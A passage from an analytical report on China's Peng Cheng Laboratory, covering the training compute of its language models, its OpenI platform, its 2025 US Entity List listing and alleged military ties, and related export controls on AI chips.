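somewhat more than the 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. With 40 billion tokens it would be only 5 × 10^22. Ding and Xiao cite the low count as evidence that a shortage of computing power held back Chinese models, and that argument is much weaker if the higher count is right. Some shortage is likely all the same, because the team gave up half its 2,048 chips midway through the run to free them for other experiments.

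By any of these counts, PanGu-α was trained on little text for its size. At 318 billion tokens, it was trained on about 1.5 tokens per parameter, close to GPT-3's 1.7. A year later, Google DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that training a smaller model on far more text makes better use of the same computation. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), or about 19 per parameter. At that ratio, the computation spent on PanGu-α would have been enough to train a model of about 60 billion parameters on more than a trillion tokens, over four times as many as the corpus contained. The curves in the PanGu-α paper are consistent with this, since the model was still improving when training stopped.

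### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu's model was larger, at 260 billion parameters, and the laboratory had a smaller part in it. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained it on Ascend 910 chips at the laboratory and Nvidia V100s at Baidu, using Baidu's PaddlePaddle software instead of MindSpore. It is unclear how much of the training each site did. Four of the paper's authors, including Gao and one of the three equal first authors, were from the laboratory, so it probably did more than lend the machine.

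The engineers found that the Ascend chips were fast at large FP16 calculations but slow to start small ones, and that they handled text of varying length badly. The engineers converted variable-sized inputs to fixed sizes and gave the model's small layers a larger share of the chips. With 22% more chips, training ran more than twice as fast. They tested this arrangement on up to 1,920 chips, nearly half of Pengcheng Cloud Brain II.

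Titan differs from PanGu-α in both design and training. One large network feeds two small ones, one for understanding text and one for writing it. Besides predicting missing words, the model learned to put shuffled sentences back in order and to match sentences with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things. Baidu labeled half the ordinary text with features such as genre, topic and length, so that users could later request text with those features.

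Baidu also wanted the model to write more credible text. It had an earlier model continue the openings of two million real paragraphs, and trained Titan to tell the real paragraphs from the generated ones. Titan could then rank its own drafts. This should catch repetition and clumsy writing but might easily miss fluent falsehoods, because Titan was not trained to tell true statements from false ones.

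Sun and colleagues report record results on 68 Chinese datasets. After further training on each task, Titan usually beat ERNIE 3.0, its 10-billion-parameter predecessor, by only a point or two. The gains were often larger without that training. On WebQA, the share of exact answers rose from 22.5% to 38%. On the idiom test, Titan scored 86.2%, over eight points more than ERNIE 3.0, but nearly nine points of its score came from an algorithm that stops the model using the same idiom for two blanks.

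Human judges also rated answers to 467 prompts from 0 to 2. Titan averaged 1.09 for accuracy, ERNIE 3.0 0.88 and PanGu-α 0.58. Baidu got PanGu-α from the laboratory's public page, so the model tested was probably one of the small versions. Titan also beat GPT-3, 1.09 to 0.72, on prompts that needed no special knowledge of China, but the comparison is weak because GPT-3 was trained mostly on English. Neither model did well on reasoning questions, where Titan scored 0.37 and GPT-3 scored 0.30.

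Titan's developers described it as insufficiently trained and still in training when it produced these results. By July 2022 it had lost its lead to a Tsinghua University model half its size, which scored 24% higher on seven Chinese datasets, according to *GLM-130B*. Titan's total training computation is unknown. Ding and Xiao give it as 28 days on 2,048 V100s, but the Baidu paper gives that figure as an estimate for GPT-3.

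### PengCheng-Mind

PengCheng-Mind (鹏城·脑海) is the model most clearly linked to the laboratory, which developed it from PanGu-α in versions with 7 billion and 201 billion parameters. Its announcement date is uncertain. File dates in Peng Cheng Laboratory's online repository suggest that the larger version had been trained on a trillion tokens by about October 2023. By April 2024 the laboratory reported 1.5 trillion tokens, with training still under way. The training text was mainly Chinese, with some English and other languages.

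The training setup works out to 3,456 chips, or 84% of Pengcheng Cloud Brain II. Training on 1.5 trillion tokens would require about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly five times as many as PanGu-α required. That would take 24 days at the chips' rated speed and perhaps ten weeks in practice. Ten weeks on that many chips is about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity, so the run could fit within the 30% that the laboratory does not open to outsiders.

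| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PanGu-α (2021) | 207 billion | about 318 billion | 1.5 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| PengCheng-Mind (2023–24) | 201 billion | 1.5 trillion | 7.5 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

PengCheng-Mind was therefore much better trained than PanGu-α, though its ratio of training tokens to parameters was still well below Chinchilla's. The large version needs 16 Ascend chips to answer questions and the small version needs one, compared with 64 for PanGu-α.

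The model's repository contains code and technical settings but no test scores, and no scores from elsewhere are known. The laboratory calls the model open source, but it asks people to apply for a trial and names no licence, so it is unclear what users may do with it. The laboratory hoped the model would become a "seed application" for China Computing NET, its network of computing centres, and encourage more researchers to use Chinese chips and software.

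The next known model in the line, PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B, is about a hundred times smaller. The laboratory, Tsinghua and a Beijing company published it in December 2025. Luo, Sun and colleagues write in *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* that they wanted to narrow the gap between companies, which keep their data and training methods secret, and researchers who have less computing power. They trained the model, which has roughly two billion parameters, on 2.2 trillion tokens, over 1,000 per parameter, using first-generation Ascend 910 chips. This exceeds Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, but the extra text produces a better small model, which needs little computing power to run.

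PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B is far more open than the earlier releases. Its code, model and training data are available under Apache 2.0, so other researchers can check and repeat the work. The model card, published by the Tsinghua group thu-pacman, describes its performance as competitive with other fully open models and close to some leading models of similar size.

### Beside the Chinese models of 2026

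Other Chinese developers have moved to a design called mixture of experts. Such a model can store a lot in its many sub-networks while using only a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues had set the design aside in 2021 because they knew of no such model that performed better than an ordinary one.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, an open model for scientific work with a trillion parameters. It has 512 experts and uses eight at a time, which amounts to about 22 billion parameters, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). It has five times as many parameters as PengCheng-Mind but needs about a ninth of the arithmetic per token.

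Huawei, too, has since developed far more advanced models than those it made with the laboratory. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model that the company trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips, with results comparable to those of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 Huawei announced an open-source successor, openPangu 2.0, according to AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0* (2026). No known test compares these models directly with PengCheng-Mind, but it is very unlikely to be competitive with them, since it dates from 2023, has an older design and has no published scores. Kaiyuan-2B is much smaller than these models. The laboratory was among the first in China to train models at this scale but no longer appears to be among the leaders.

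### Shennong and other specialised models

The laboratory has also built models for narrower tasks. Gao's slides list four besides PanGu-α, for images, mixed media, translation and graphs (data about how things are connected). In one experiment, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α on 300 gigabytes of Chinese text and 10 gigabytes each of Urdu, Arabic, Thai and Hindi. The slides list its score for translating Arabic into Chinese as 43.7, compared with 34.3 for Baidu's system, but omit the test set and scoring method.

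Shennong (鹏程·神农) is a platform for drug research. Its tasks include predicting the shapes of proteins and proposing new molecules, such as peptides (short chains of amino acids) meant to kill bacteria. A language model can help with peptides because their sequences resemble text, with each amino acid as a token. Laboratory experiments must then show whether the peptides work. MindSpore listed biology among the "remarkable achievements" of the laboratory's work with Huawei in 2022 but gave no results, and it is unclear whether Shennong has produced a useful drug candidate.

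### OpenI

The laboratory published PanGu-α and PengCheng-Mind on OpenI (启智), a platform that works partly like the code-sharing site GitHub. Users can store code, models and datasets there, and use its tools to label data and to train and deploy models. A developer can therefore find a model and run it on Ascend chips in the same place. The national AI alliance that Gao chairs organises the OpenI community, and the laboratory supplies much of the computing power.

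In slides from about 2021, Gao counts 516 datasets on the wider platform and describes iHub, a companion site with more than 26,000 projects but only about 1,500 contributors. Most of the projects were probably copies of code from elsewhere, since the slides mention 20,000 copied AI algorithms. Gao describes iHub as a strategic store of open-source code for China, and copies are useful for that if developers lose access to a foreign site, but they are poor evidence of how much new software the community writes.

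Students and contest entrants were important early users. OpenI held events at nine universities, and national AI contests in 2019 and 2020 drew about 10,000 people and more than 40,000 entries. The later rounds ran on the Pengcheng Cloud Brain. The contests also produced datasets, including two million frames of video, more than a million labelled satellite-image samples, and a collection for recognising the same person on different cameras.

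More recent projects on OpenI include an improved PanGu, a tool that shrinks the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α to run on one chip instead of eight, and a conversion of Meta's LLaMA model to MindSpore. The site also advertised a contest to encourage the laboratory's own staff to use Pengcheng Cloud Brain II, which suggests that even people with easy access to the machine were not using it as much as the laboratory wanted. Current user numbers are not public, so it is hard to tell how many developers use OpenI by choice and how many come for a contest or the computing time.

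## The US export listing and the evidence behind it

The United States put Peng Cheng Laboratory on its Entity List on 6 January 2025, accusing it of seeking American goods for China's military modernization. The US government published no evidence for the accusation, so outsiders have to judge it from the laboratory's partners and its work on network security.

### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing later widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). An organisation can be listed without having broken an export rule.

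A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations are on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list. To add an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower standard than proof in court. A listed organisation can apply in writing for removal, and the committee's decision is final.

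The laboratory's entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines these items, which include:

- everything in the United States, and American goods wherever they are
- foreign goods in which controlled American parts or software exceed a set share of the value, usually 25% for sales to China
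- some foreign goods made with particular American technology.

For example, a Japanese instrument worth $100,000 would normally need a licence if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20,000. "All items" also covers American goods too ordinary to appear on the US control list, such as office equipment. The regulations exclude published information, most published software, and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists are free to publish.

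Applications to supply the laboratory face a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Approval is possible, but a small sale would rarely justify the effort.

Ten days after listing the laboratory, the US government listed the Chinese chip designer Sophgo with a "footnote 4" mark. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), this mark extends the licence requirement to more foreign goods made with American technology. The laboratory's entry had no such mark, so foreign companies could still sell it many products with little American content, although separate rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to the whole of China.

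### The rule of 6 January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 13 organisations, 11 of them Chinese. The committee described what four of the Chinese companies had supplied to the military. One of them, Chengdu RML, had allegedly provided precision-guided missiles.

The other seven, including Peng Cheng Laboratory, were listed for the same reasons. Two are optics institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three are small technology companies. The last is Ji Hua Laboratory in Foshan, which Guangdong launched alongside Peng Cheng.

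The committee's main charge is that these seven acquired, or tried to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernization. It also alleges "demonstrable ties to activities of concern", which include:

- developing hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound
- designing and modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight
- using proprietary software to model weapons design and the damage weapons cause
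- otherwise supporting military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

The rule does not specify which of these activities applies to which organisation, or what any of them tried to buy. Pengcheng Cloud Brain II is poorly suited to simulating hypersonic flight because it uses FP16 chips, though researchers could still use it to train a neural network that imitates a slower simulation. On the public evidence, military-civil fusion fits the laboratory best of the four reasons, but it is also the vaguest.

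The laboratory's entry includes an address in Harbin, in China's far north-east. Harbin Institute of Technology, whose Shenzhen campus was the laboratory's main host, is based there. The university has close ties to the defence industry, and the United States listed it in 2020. The address may therefore point to joint work that worried US officials, but the rule does not explain why the address is included.

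The rule also does not mention AI, language models or the Pengcheng Cloud Brain. US officials did cite AI in other cases. Ten days later they listed the Beijing company Zhipu and nine related companies for supporting military modernization through "advanced artificial intelligence research", according to the Federal Register (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) states that they listed another 80 organisations in March 2025, partly to restrict China's access to exascale computing for military use. The laboratory's language models were therefore probably not the main reason for its listing, and the listing is weak evidence of how highly the US government rates them.

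China's commerce ministry objected the next day. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and damaging global supply chains, according to Beijing Review's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'* (2025). The reported statement does not address the charges against any particular organisation. The laboratory is not known to have replied publicly.

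### The cyber range and military ties

A cyber range is a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers without affecting real systems. Most ranges consist of virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. The same range can train a power company's security staff or a military hacking team, so having one is not in itself evidence of military work.

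*Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found cyber ranges built or under construction in 19 of China's 34 provinces. It examined five with links to the military or security services, including Peng Cheng Laboratory's. The laboratory hosts ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, cybersecurity development and AI. It ordered the AI range within months of opening, and the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin won a contract to build it.

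Some of this work has a clear civilian purpose. Cary thinks the industrial research is meant to protect connected factory equipment, and a state automotive research centre is involved in the work on cars. The laboratory has also held public conferences on cyber ranges and helped host a national cybersecurity competition in 2021.

Cary bases his case for military use on the laboratory's partners. He counts 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies, including the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and several state-owned defence groups. Another partner, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has links to state-sponsored hacking campaigns. Li Jianhua, a professor there who is involved with Peng Cheng, runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studies AI for cyber attack and defence.

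Cary infers from these links that the PLA may use the range to practise offensive operations. Elsewhere in the study he makes a stronger claim, that state hacking teams will "likely" use the laboratory, but he offers no direct evidence that they have. The laboratory had 59 partners, including many of China's leading technical institutions, so some were likely to be military. Still, a formal partnership with a military university is a real tie, and the laboratory itself names the university as a partner.

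MERICS adds that Fang Binxing, often called the father of the "Great Firewall", China's internet censorship system, was behind the range's creation. Fang has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective. This makes offensive research at the laboratory more plausible, but his opinions do not show what its users do. MERICS also writes that the PLA "is believed" to practise offensive operations on the range. This is a stronger claim than Cary's "may", but MERICS gives no direct evidence for it.

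Such evidence is rare for any Chinese range. Cary told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a set of leaked documents gave foreign analysts their first look at explicit Chinese statements about targeting foreign networks. No such documents are known from Peng Cheng Laboratory. Its military ties are well supported, and military use of its range is plausible, but there is no public evidence for the specific US charge that it sought American goods to support military modernization.

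### How Western analysts rate the laboratory

In its 2025 assessment, MERICS credits the laboratory with "crucial support" for advanced AI research and language models. Its main evidence is that the Pengcheng Cloud Brain helped Huawei and Baidu train models. Those models, PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, date from 2021. MERICS's more recent example is that the machine now runs Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. Running a finished model is useful to researchers but takes much less computing power and expertise than training one. MERICS does not estimate the laboratory's share of China's AI computing or compare its models with those of companies, so the evidence shows the laboratory more as a provider of computing than as a leading developer.

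Cary reached a similar view in 2022. He described the computing power used for PanGu as the laboratory's most famous contribution to public research, and took the laboratory's rapid entry into national projects as a sign that other leading researchers respected it. He also estimated that Pengcheng Cloud Brain II was half as fast as Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the TOP500 ranking until May 2022. That is about right in FP16, where Fugaku's peak is roughly 2,000 petaFLOPS, but not for scientific simulation in FP64.

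Cary and MERICS differ more on how closely the state directs the laboratory. Cary thought its cooperation with other cybersecurity institutions had developed without central orders. MERICS treats the laboratory as part of the national laboratory system and describes it as building infrastructure for military-civil fusion. Both could be right, since the laboratory's status rose after its founding and the two accounts describe different activities.

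MERICS is less convincing when it infers a military purpose from the laboratory's research fields. It says the laboratory's scientists in "frontier and strategic" disciplines are likely to aid military-civil fusion directly. One of its examples is research on interactive media, which could serve information operations. Many civilian AI laboratories outside China would meet the same test. MERICS's concern about Gao's "city brain" is more specific, because Chinese cities already use smart-city systems for mass surveillance, but MERICS does not identify a surveillance system that the laboratory has built.

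### What the listing cuts off

The listing at first changed little for the most advanced AI chips, because exporters already needed a licence to sell them to anyone in China. It began to matter more in January 2026, when the United States eased its policy on Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications to sell these chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial.

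Listed organisations do not benefit from this. Exporters must confirm that barred users will have no access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects buyers in China to screen their own customers. A Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s therefore could not rent them to the laboratory.

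Losing other American products may be more serious. Communications research like the laboratory's uses precise measuring instruments and chip-design software, which American companies are particularly good at making. It is not known how much the laboratory used either before 2025.

Peng Cheng Laboratory can still buy Huawei's chips, which it was already using for its main computers. It can also read published research and use most open-source software, including American tools for training AI.

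Joint research is legal if it is fundamental research and needs no controlled equipment or data. Under its guidance, the Bureau treats employees of a listed university, but not students, like the university itself, so an American company may need a licence to show those employees controlled technology even inside the United States. If the same reasoning applies to the laboratory, its doctoral students, who receive their degrees from partner universities, face fewer restrictions than its staff. The Bureau also regards any dealing with a listed organisation as a "red flag", which may deter partners even from legal projects.

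There is no public record of a lost purchase, cancelled project or departing partner. Since the listing, the laboratory has topped the IO500 storage ranking and begun trial operation of Pengcheng Cloud Brain III. That machine was still unfinished after the 2021–2025 plan that included it had ended, but there is no evidence that the listing delayed it. A shortage of Chinese chips or ordinary construction problems could equally have done so.

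The laboratory remains active abroad. Zhu (2026) reported in *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会* that it exhibited at a UN telecoms agency summit in Geneva in July 2026. It showed a prototype 6G base station, a translation platform that covers endangered languages, and a system for monitoring financial algorithms, which won a first prize. The base station sends the parts of an image or video that matter most for the task, and in tests over weak connections it transmitted about 2.5 times as efficiently.

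The laboratory told Zhu that it wanted more European partners and would invite foreign institutions to join a planned World Computing Network Alliance. But an exhibition is only weak evidence of continuing research ties. MERICS's count of papers with Europe-based co-authors stops in 2022, so it cannot show whether collaboration fell after the listing. A count for 2025 and 2026 would be a better test.

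### The supercomputer next door

The National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, a separate body that helped found Peng Cheng Laboratory, provides a longer record of what an organisation can do after being listed. The United States listed it in April 2021. Five years later, its LineShine machine ranked first in the TOP500, the first Chinese system to do so since 2017. People's Daily Online calls LineShine and Pengcheng Cloud Brain III the "super twin brains" of Shenzhen's Guangming Science City.

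Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, two years after the listing, according to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. The machine has 22,680 nodes with two Chinese LX2 processors each:

22,680 × 2 × 304 cores ≈ 13.79 million cores.

It uses no GPUs because each core has its own circuits for the matrix multiplication used in AI and many simulations. Its software works with PyTorch, a widely used AI framework that began at the American company Meta. The listing could not prevent this because PyTorch is published openly.

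An Entity List entry did not stop a Shenzhen institution from building LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer. How much the listing hindered the work is much less clear, though one visible effect is higher electricity use. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its efficiency as 52.07 billion operations a second per watt, compared with 60.94 for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would have needed about 36 megawatts for its test instead of 42.

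That is a modest penalty, but the machine's price is not public. Dongarra notes that the processor's manufacturer and production process are also undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how many chips failed in production or how far the factory relied on foreign equipment. It is also unknown whether the centre would have built such a machine sooner with American parts. The listing may even have encouraged China to spend more on its own processors.

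The case also provides little evidence about AI training. LineShine came fourth in a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, at 7.92 exaFLOPS, and TOP500 attributes its modest gain from lower precision to the lack of dedicated AI accelerators. LineShine's theoretical FP16 peak is about 11 exaFLOPS, roughly two thirds of the 16 exaFLOPS planned for Pengcheng Cloud Brain III, if that figure is also for FP16.

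### The 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese organisations can avoid importing restricted chips by renting time on them in another country. The United States moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to certain users. These include any "entity headquartered in" China and any whose ultimate parent company is based there.

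The rule most likely covers Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The rule's summary refers to "companies", but the fuller description of the control uses the broader word "entity", which the US government also uses for the laboratory on the Entity List. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but this exemption would not help the laboratory.

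Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese users have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Officials will review applications under this rule case by case, although the laboratory's listing would still count against it. The rule will probably have little practical effect on the laboratory, which is not known to rent American chips abroad and already runs its main computers on Chinese ones.
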